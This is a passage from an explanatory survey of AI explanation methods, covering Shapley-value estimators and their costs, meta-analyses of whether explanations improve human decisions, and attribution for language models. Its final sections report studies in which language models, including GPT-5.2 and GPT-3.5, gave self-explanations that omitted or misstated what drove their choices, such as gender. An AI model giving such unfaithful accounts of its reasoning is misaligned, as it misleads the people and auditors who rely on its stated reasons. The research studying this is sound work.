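| Regression-adjusted trees | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight games (1.50), followed by the regression-adjusted method (2.62), but it came second on both neural networks, the text and image models. Every game with more than 16 features used a tree model, because researchers can calculate the exact answer for trees. Another method, which ignores interactions among five or more features, did better than OddSHAP on most tree models at the same budget but much worse on the two networks. Results from trees may therefore not hold for a large network with many features.

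### Choosing each query in turn

All these methods fix how they sample before querying the model. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs so far to choose each new query. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each group's output and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then queries the group expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This saves queries but requires a lot of calculation between them, up to 23 hours for a run of 2,048 queries.

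*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) made this 233 to 1,634 times faster at about the same accuracy. It models only the odd part of the game, queries groups in pairs and refits the statistical model less often. The researchers compared it with six other estimators, including OddSHAP, using budgets of 256 to 8,192 queries and measuring squared error relative to the size of the exact values. The 15 games had 13 to 111 features and came from vision and language models, a tabular foundation model and boosted trees.

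On the 14 games tested at every budget, ShapleyOG had the best average rank at each budget, between 1.3 and 1.5, against 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It sometimes matched rivals while using about half as many queries. It did less well on some games with 20 features or fewer, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why. If a query takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner, because ShapleyOG spends so long choosing. If a query takes a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time.

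Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams, because R. Teal Witter is an author of Leverage SHAP, the regression-adjusted method, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG. The ShapleyOG comparison also left out EASE, a May 2026 estimator that had outperformed existing methods in its developers' tests.

### Why the best method depends on the budget

EASE comes from Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, who showed that many estimators share the same main error term:

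mean squared error ≈ σ² / m

where m is the number of queries. The quantity σ² depends on how the method samples groups and how closely its surrogate, stated or implicit, matches the model. KernelSHAP's implicit surrogate is a weighted sum.

A flexible surrogate can reduce σ² greatly, but only with enough data. On a small budget it overfits the sample, so a plain regression may do better. Witter and colleagues found that their tree-based method was less accurate than KernelSHAP at low budgets but generally more accurate than even Leverage SHAP at larger ones. When there are fewer than ten queries per feature, OddSHAP skips its regression and returns the boosted trees' Shapley values instead.

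An uncorrected surrogate, by contrast, can do well with few queries because it smooths out noise, but if it cannot represent the model exactly, adding queries eventually stops reducing its error. Witter and colleagues cite one such tree-based method that beat KernelSHAP with up to five queries per feature but did worse than it with more. As the number of queries approaches the total number of groups, methods that never repeat a query become exact, so the choice between them hardly matters.

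### Other ways to save queries

The analyst can reduce the number of queries by grouping features and explaining the groups. The image game in the OddSHAP tests divided each picture into 16 patches, so 65,536 queries gave exact values. The explanation then cannot show which part of a patch mattered, and grouping can also change how credit is divided. If a score is 1 for applicants with all three features and 0 for everyone else, each feature gets 1/3. Merging two of them gives the pair 1/2, although their separate shares add up to 2/3.

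Another option is to train a second neural network to output all the Shapley values at once. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses this approach, called FastSHAP, on models that answer questions about images, because accurate sampling can take thousands of model runs per case. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains a similar explainer for neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are functions.

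Whether training an explainer saves computation depends on how many explanations the analyst needs. If training takes 10 million queries and sampling takes 3,000 per case, the explainer starts to save queries after about 3,300 cases, provided the lender doesn't replace the model first. FastSHAP also shifts its outputs to sum to the correct total, so the total is no evidence that the individual values are right. An explainer trained on ordinary applicants may be least accurate for unusual applicants, who may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

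Model-specific shortcuts can be both fast and exact. TreeSHAP reads the splits of a decision tree, so it doesn't have to query every group. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, cover models whose output is a product of one factor uⱼ per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. In the simplest case, an absent feature has a factor of 1, and the sum over groups reduces to a single integral:

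φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ Π over j ≠ i of (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt

If each of three features doubles the output, the integral of (1 + t)² from 0 to 1 gives each feature a contribution of 7/3, which is a third of the total rise from 1 to 8. In a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

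These shortcuts are not model-agnostic. A bank can run TreeSHAP on its own boosted trees, but a refused applicant who can only submit applications cannot. The bank can't use it either if it switches to a neural network. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on the exact SHAP values. Estimators that only query the model can still use TreeSHAP by applying it to a tree-based surrogate.

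### One budget in queries and dollars

Suppose a lender sends each thirty-field application to a commercial language model, using 1,000 input tokens (word fragments) and 20 output tokens per call. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so one call costs $0.0088. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5, or $0.0011 per call.

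| Budget for one explanation | Calls | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups per feature | 300 | $2.64 | $0.33 |
| 100 groups per feature | 3,000 | $26.40 | $3.30 |
| 100 per feature, averaged over 50 applicants | 150,000 | $1,320 | $165 |
| Every group, one baseline | 1.07 billion | $9.4 million | $1.2 million |

Explaining 10,000 refusals with Astra, at 3,000 calls each, would cost $264,000. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each score, the cost per explanation would rise from $26.40 to $86.40. Batch processing can reduce the cost; Anthropic, for example, charges half price for it. Batches suit methods that fix their queries in advance. ShapleyOG could use them too, but it would have to wait for the answers each time it refits its statistical model.

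The dollar figures will soon be out of date. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% about five weeks after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The number of calls is a more lasting measure of cost. For a small model on the lender's own computer, 3,000 evaluations may cost almost nothing.

### The error that more queries cannot remove

An estimated Shapley value can be wrong in two ways. It can differ from the exact value, and the exact value can differ from what the user needed to know. The benchmarks above measure only the first error. Musco and Witter state that their method estimates Shapley values for a fixed v, so the analyst has already chosen the baseline and how to remove features. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise exclude from their guarantee any error from using a limited sample of background applicants. A larger sample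 would reduce that error but would not show whether those applicants were the right comparison.

Applicant Two may want to know how a steady salary would change the score. The exact Shapley value does not show this and takes eight queries to calculate, while comparing the scores with and without a salary takes only two. For the thirty-field application, the same comparison would cost less than two cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. The $26.40 explanation would not show the salary's effect even if it estimated the Shapley value very precisely.

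## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

To test whether explanations improve people's decisions, researchers give one group an AI's predictions and another group the same predictions with explanations, then compare the groups' decisions. Pooled results show that people decide much better with an AI's help than without it, but that explanations contribute very little to the improvement.

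### The size of the average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how many classification decisions people got right. The tasks varied widely, so Haag put the results on a common scale:

standardised difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

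People who had AI predictions with explanations scored 0.52 higher than people with no support (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but that difference combines the benefits of the predictions and the explanations. When the comparison group also had the predictions, the difference was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants.

Suppose loan officers who see only a model's predictions get 70% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would raise the average to 70.9%, or nine more correct decisions per thousand. At $26.40 per explanation, each additional correct decision would cost the bank about $2,900. If accuracy is normally distributed, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would be more accurate than one without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. With an effect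 of 0.52 standard deviations, this would rise to 64%.

A single experiment can easily miss an effect this small. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and with 100 in each group the chance is only about 10%. One null result is therefore weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

The true effect may be smaller than 0.09, because the studies that Haag rated as having a higher risk of bias reported larger effects. Sources of bias included poorly documented random assignment and excluding participants afterwards.

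| Studies comparing explanations with AI alone | Standardised difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | Yes |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | No |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall difference falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. Feature attribution is the only type of explanation with a significant effect, but the types do not differ significantly from one another. The interval for counterfactuals and anchors runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be better or worse than feature attribution.

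### Other meta-analyses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...*, covered only nine articles. They estimated that explanations added 0.07 to the effect of AI alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. This is close to Haag's estimate, although they counted confidence scores as explanations in some studies. They also calculated that the true effect in a new setting would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a lot in some settings and do real harm in others, even though the average effect is small.

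For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People working with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

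The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). However, this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI systems. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it is weak evidence about feature scores for a credit model.

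| Meta-analysis | Articles | AI support against people alone | What explanations add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07, not significant |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 0.64 | No significant difference |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.09, significant |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 | 0.53 | Larger gains, exploratory |

### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers most often blame these disappointing results on *over-reliance*, which is the share of an AI's wrong predictions that people accept. An explanation may make every prediction more convincing, when it is supposed to help people notice the wrong ones.

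Deferring to the AI more often can raise people's accuracy even if they don't understand the model any better. Suppose a loan officer judges 70 of 100 applications correctly and the AI judges 84 correctly. Both are right on 62 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 30, and the AI is right on 22 of those and the officer on 8. The table shows what happens if the officer defers more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

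| Disagreements in which the officer follows the AI | Final accuracy | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 75% |
| 80% | 81.2% | 90% |
| 100% | 84% | 100% |

An explanation that moved the officer from the first row to the second would look useful in an experiment, but the bank would do even better by letting the AI decide alone. If the officer and the AI were equally accurate, deferring to the AI more often would not change accuracy.

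*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, such as words highlighted by LIME.

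In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people working alone scored 82% on beer reviews and the AI scored 84%. People working with the AI scored 89% when they saw only its confidence and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. Explanations brought no significant improvement on book reviews or law questions either. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

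The 2024 meta-analysis also suggests that people and AI together do better than either alone when the people are better than the AI at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, where people scored only 55% and the AI 73%, the combination scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

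### Making people think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied over-reliance by showing 199 participants photographs of meals and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used *cognitive forcing*, in which participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask for the suggestion.

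| Correct choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing only partly reduced the damage from wrong advice, and overall accuracy barely changed. The fall from 49% to 8% shows that following an AI's advice can lead people to make errors they would have avoided alone, even when they are given an explanation. It does not isolate the effect of explanations, because every AI design in the experiment included one.

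Many people may hardly read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate. Each participant made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

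Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, so they weren't simply careless. The hidden instruction also appeared in an easy case where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, which gave them little reason to read on. They spent nearly twice as long on the AI's advice when it contradicted their choice.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

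Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice about effort and not a fixed human weakness. People can accept the AI's answer at no effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. A simple version of their account is that people will check if

(improvement in the chance of being right) × (value of being right) > effort of checking

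In many earlier experiments, checking the AI's answer took about as much work as doing the task. When the task was to answer a question about a passage, for example, the AI's written explanation might take as long to read as the passage itself. Explanations would then give people no reason to stop accepting the AI's answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort in five studies with 731 participants, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The explanation highlighted the AI's route to the exit it named, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made no notable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and increased accuracy. The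 researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 by 25 mazes too.

Later studies in the series supported the account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. For example, a highlighted route was easier to check than one written out as "left, up, right". People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a right answer.

The maze results show that explanations can improve decisions, but a highlighted route lets people see that an answer is wrong if the route crosses a wall. Feature scores don't offer such a check. If SHAP gives an applicant 0.3 for salary and 0.3 for savings, a loan officer can check that the applicant has both, but can't tell from the scores whether the applicant will repay. The officer still has to assess the application in the usual way. This suggests that feature scores would do little to improve routine lending decisions,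 even when they are exact.

### Trials with professionals

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers, but two studies of card fraud used professional analysts. The results of those two studies show how much a trial's design can affect its outcome.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed online orders for fraud with the transaction data alone, with a model's risk score, or with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. The study reported that explanations significantly increased accuracy. However, it resampled the orders so that half were fraudulent, and it counted every mistake equally.

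Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the company's real review queue. Analysts could pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The number of orders in each condition rose to 500, and two new conditions showed random or irrelevant explanations. The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost:

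percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue that perfect decisions would have brought

This measure gives more weight to expensive orders and sets different costs for approving a fraud and blocking an honest customer. With it, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that analysts made better decisions with any of the three methods than without explanations.

A change in the share of fraudulent orders could by itself reverse a result. Suppose explanations make analysts more suspicious, so that they block an extra 10% of fraudulent orders and an extra 5% of honest ones. If 50 of 100 orders are fraudulent, the analysts block 5 more fraudulent orders and 2.5 more honest ones, so their accuracy rises. If 15 are fraudulent, they block 1.5 more fraudulent orders and 4.25 more honest ones, so their accuracy falls.

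The second study, which included several researchers from the first, is the better guide to this company's work, but it still had only three analysts. It covered mainly orders about which the model was uncertain, since the company approves or rejects most of the rest automatically. An explanation of an uncertain score may be of little use, so the result might differ for clearer cases.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a trial in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues collected, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.66 unaided to 0.78 with the system, while the model alone scored 0.81. The system clearly helped, but nobody tested the doctors with the model's predictions without the explanations, so the trial gives no evidence that the explanations contributed.

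### Whether more faithful explanations help more

If faithfulness made explanations useful, trials with more faithful explanations should show larger gains in people's decisions. Haag could not test this, because most studies did not report whether their explanations were valid. As a result, little evidence links the faithfulness scores in one set of papers to the tests of people in another.

Bansal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether faithfulness matters. In two of their conditions, a researcher read each review and marked a convincing phrase for each possible answer, without trying to find out which words the model had used. Accuracy on beer or book reviews did not differ significantly between these highlights and LIME's, which are at least meant to describe the model. The random highlighting that Guo and colleagues re-analysed also helped people almost as much as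 the real highlighting. Neither result suggests that faithfulness was what mattered in those tasks.

That may be because people could judge a review without knowing anything about the model. Faithfulness should matter more when the decision-maker has information that the model lacks. Suppose the loan model recommends approving an applicant who has a salary and a clean payment record but no savings, and the loan officer knows that the applicant's employer is about to close. An explanation that correctly attributes the approval to the salary gives the officer a reason to override it, but if the explanation wrongly attributes it to the payment record, the officer may not see the problem. Testing this directly would require varying the faithfulness of explanations while keeping their length and appearance the same.

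Easier tests on people are not a reliable substitute for testing them on the real task. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted an AI's outputs did not show how well they would do on the real task with its help. Simulatability, which measures this ability to predict outputs, may therefore be a poor guide to an explanation's usefulness.

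People's opinions of an explanation can be a misleading guide to whether it improves their decisions, so a bank that chose explanations by satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong ones. On beer reviews, 70% of Bansal's participants who saw the researcher's highlights found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. In the meal experiment, participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people found counterfactuals harder to understand but used them well.

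### Learning, debugging and contesting

Defenders of explanations can object that most of these trials test quick classification, which may be the task that needs explanations least. Haag excluded studies that showed explanations only after each task, to help people with the next one, and studies that asked people to predict the model's output. The figure of 0.09 therefore does not cover those uses.

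The evidence is most encouraging for learning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger and colleagues compared the people-and-AI combination with whichever did better alone:

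| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback on the right answer | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. But no experiment deliberately varied feedback, and those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Bansal's participants got feedback after every case and outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

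A few experiments have measured learning more directly. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw an explanation without the AI's recommendation and had to reach their own conclusion. People who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from this than others did. The 2024 paper on contrastive explanations reports that explanations built around people's likely misconceptions can improve their decision-making skills. Loan officers trained this way could keep those skills after their bank stops using the model.

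The best-known evidence that explanations help with debugging is a set of examples, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" and the pneumonia model's dangerous rule about asthma. These examples show that explanations can reveal faults, but not how often developers find faults with them or how many false alarms they raise. Bansal and colleagues also cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

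The trials described here are even less informative about whether explanations help people contest decisions. They measured whether decision-makers chose correctly, not whether refused applicants noticed mistakes or won appeals. Applicants have more reason to read an explanation than Spillner's participants had, because the decision has gone against them and they know their own circumstances. A lender could test which explanations help people notice mistakes by inserting recording errors into invented applications, giving each volunteer the applicant's true details, and counting the errors found with each type of explanation. Feature scores that omit the recorded values might do badly, even if they describe the model accurately.

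## Whether the measures carry over to language models

Suppose the lender replaces its three-question form with a letter from the applicant. A large language model reads the letter, makes the decision and writes a few sentences of explanation. Refused applicants still want to know why. Outsiders can usually reach the strongest models only through an interface that takes and returns text, so model-agnostic methods are often the only ones they can use.

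These methods are harder to apply to language models. A 300-word letter has 2³⁰⁰ possible groups of words, far too many to test. The output is text, so the analyst has to turn it into a number before calculating a Shapley value or fitting LIME. Deleting a word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "never" is removed from "I have never missed a payment". Every query costs money, and a single query may not show what a deletion did, because the same letter may get a different decision on a second attempt.

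### Attribution by deleting parts of the prompt

*Context attribution* scores each part of the supplied text by its effect on the response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from citation, which points to text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, there may be no supporting text to cite, but attribution should still give the misread sentence a high score.

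The analyst first has to choose the unit of text to delete and score. Scoring single words gives the most detail, but it takes more queries and leaves broken sentences. Deleting whole sentences keeps the letter readable and removes the claim about missed payments without reversing it, but the scores cannot show which word mattered. For a long file, the unit might be a paragraph or a document.

The analyst also has to choose an output score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability that the model would give its original response again, word for word:

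f(S) = p(R | S, Q)

where R is the response, S is the set of sentences kept and Q is the question. They can also score one sentence of the response. This probability can fall when only the wording would change, so the probability of approval would suit the lender better. If the interface returns no probabilities, the analyst has to send each shortened letter many times and count the approvals. With 100 responses, the standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points.

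ContextCite repeatedly deletes a random selection of sentences and records f(S). It then fits a weighted sum to log(f/(1 − f)), which, unlike a probability, can take any value. Each sentence's weight is its attribution. The procedure resembles LIME without the distance weighting. Because a response often depends on only a few sentences, ContextCite uses Lasso, which sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

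### Finding interactions among many units

A weighted sum of sentences, like LIME's fit to the loan model, cannot express interactions. Adding a term for each group of sentences would solve this, but 100 sentences form about 79 million groups of five or fewer. *SPEX* (2025) avoids checking every group by assuming that only a few matter. In a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant.

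SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 units. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) produced equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many queries. They noticed that strong interactions tend to contain smaller strong ones. When they dropped one unit from a strong interaction, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn such patterns well because each branch adds one condition at a time, so ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on shortened prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees.

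Butler and colleagues tested it on film reviews, two question-answering tasks and image captions, with between 60 and 512 units per input. On average, its explanations predicted the outputs for new random deletions 15% to 25% more faithfully than a weighted sum did. These deletions remove about half the units, so the result mainly describes how the models respond to heavily damaged text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's outputs on masked prompts, which supports the assumption that few interactions matter.

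The table compares costs, assuming a 2,000-token prompt of 100 sentences, 20 output tokens per call, GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, and an interface that returns the necessary score.

| Method | Calls | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, with as many calls as in its example | 32 | $0.28 |
| Deleting each sentence in turn | 100 | $1.66 |
| ProxySPEX, at its largest tested budget | 5,315 | $47 |
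| SPEX | 20,000 | $176 |

Several 2026 methods try to improve on this. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). It extracts interactions from the trees much faster and can handle more than 1,000 units. In tests on 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX. They could calculate exact answers by querying every group only for inputs with up to 25 units. For larger inputs, they relied on models whose structure gives the answer, such as decision trees, so the low error may not hold for long prompts.

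*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model that explains responses without any queries, but this model would need more varied training data to handle long prompts reliably. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of deleting each token, and the number of calls this takes does not grow with the prompt's length. Their method needs the model's gradients, so an outsider cannot use it through an ordinary interface.

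### When the model already knows what a passage says

Suppose the prompt includes the lender's policy that a salary or savings is enough, and the model also learned this policy in training. Deleting the policy from the prompt doesn't change the output, because the model can use what it learned instead, just as an applicant with savings can qualify without a salary. The deleted passage therefore gets a score near zero.

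Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods for this problem. They compared each model before and after training it on some of the relevant facts, and measured correctness instead of the probability of the original wording:

- *Utility* is the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model sees only the top-ranked passages.
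- *Removal impact* is the share lost when those passages are missing.
- *Consistency* is how far the method ranks the passages in the same order before and after training, with 1 for identical rankings.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B, using the top three passages for the first two measures:

| Method | Utility | Removal impact | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
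| TracLLM | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| AttriBoT | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| TokenShapley | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

No method kept its ranking stable. Trinh and colleagues consider this instability unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that attribution should credit no part of the context if the model answers from its training. A score near zero correctly indicates that deleting the passage would change nothing. It is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. An auditor who discarded the lender's policy for that reason would lose the text needed to check the decision.

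### Credit for the steps of an agent's instructions

The same approach works for language-model agents that follow written instructions. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated each step of the instructions as a player in a Shapley game whose output is the agent's success rate. They took three sets of instructions, each with 9 to 11 steps, and ran every possible selection of steps on three test cases, for a total of 10,752 runs.

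Success fell faster when they removed the steps with the highest Shapley values than when they used simpler rankings. Valuable steps tended to link a condition to an action, such as when a scheduling program should consider another machine. A background remark about Word's file format had a slightly negative value. They also developed an estimator that uses earlier results to choose the next query, as the adaptive one from Rundel and colleagues does. A high value can be hard to interpret when each step depends on the one before, because removing any step then stops the whole process, whether or not the instruction is well written.

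### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also explain its own decision. Its explanation can describe an interaction directly ("either a salary or savings would have been enough") and requires only a few more output tokens. But the model may write a plausible reason that had no influence on its decision.

One test is *counterfactual simulatability*, which asks whether the stated reason helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieves:

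normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the changed question described another real person who differed in at most two features. Five other language models were the readers. Explanations from all 18 models helped them, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

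Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five readers. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to choose which pedestrians a car would hit. It chose to let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved the predictions of both human participants and language models, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

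A low gain can result from randomness in the model as well as from a poor explanation. The same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that faithfulness tests overlook this. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have given a gain of only 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of this model's shortfall from 100%.

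### Influences that the explanation omits

Another test changes one concept in a question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

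Their measure compares two numbers for each concept. The *causal effect* is the average change in the model's answers when the concept changes:

effect = average over new values of Σ p′(y) · log[ p′(y) / p(y) ]

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) is its probability after the change. With natural logarithms, the effect of gender in the nursing example is 0.42. The other number is the share of explanations that cite the concept, which for gender is zero. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. A second language model identifies the concepts, edits the questions and reads the explanations, so the test needs only an interface to the model under study.

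The correlation depends on how often the model cites each concept relative to the others, not on how often it cites them overall. A model that cited its strongest influence in 4% of explanations, one half as strong in 2% and irrelevant concepts in none would get a perfect score, although nearly all its explanations would omit what mattered. The test also changes only one concept at a time, so it misses concepts that can substitute for each other. If either Applicant One's salary or savings were enough to produce the model's answer, changing just one would have no effect, and an explanation that correctly named both would get no credit.

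More recent models also leave some influences out of their explanations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the scenarios it gave to GPT-5.5, o3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. When a model had justified a decision by its expected value, the decision changed in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. However, the explanations did not mention some factors that substantially changed decisions.

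Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results, in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour. The explanations did not help any of five reader models predict which edits would change that behaviour.

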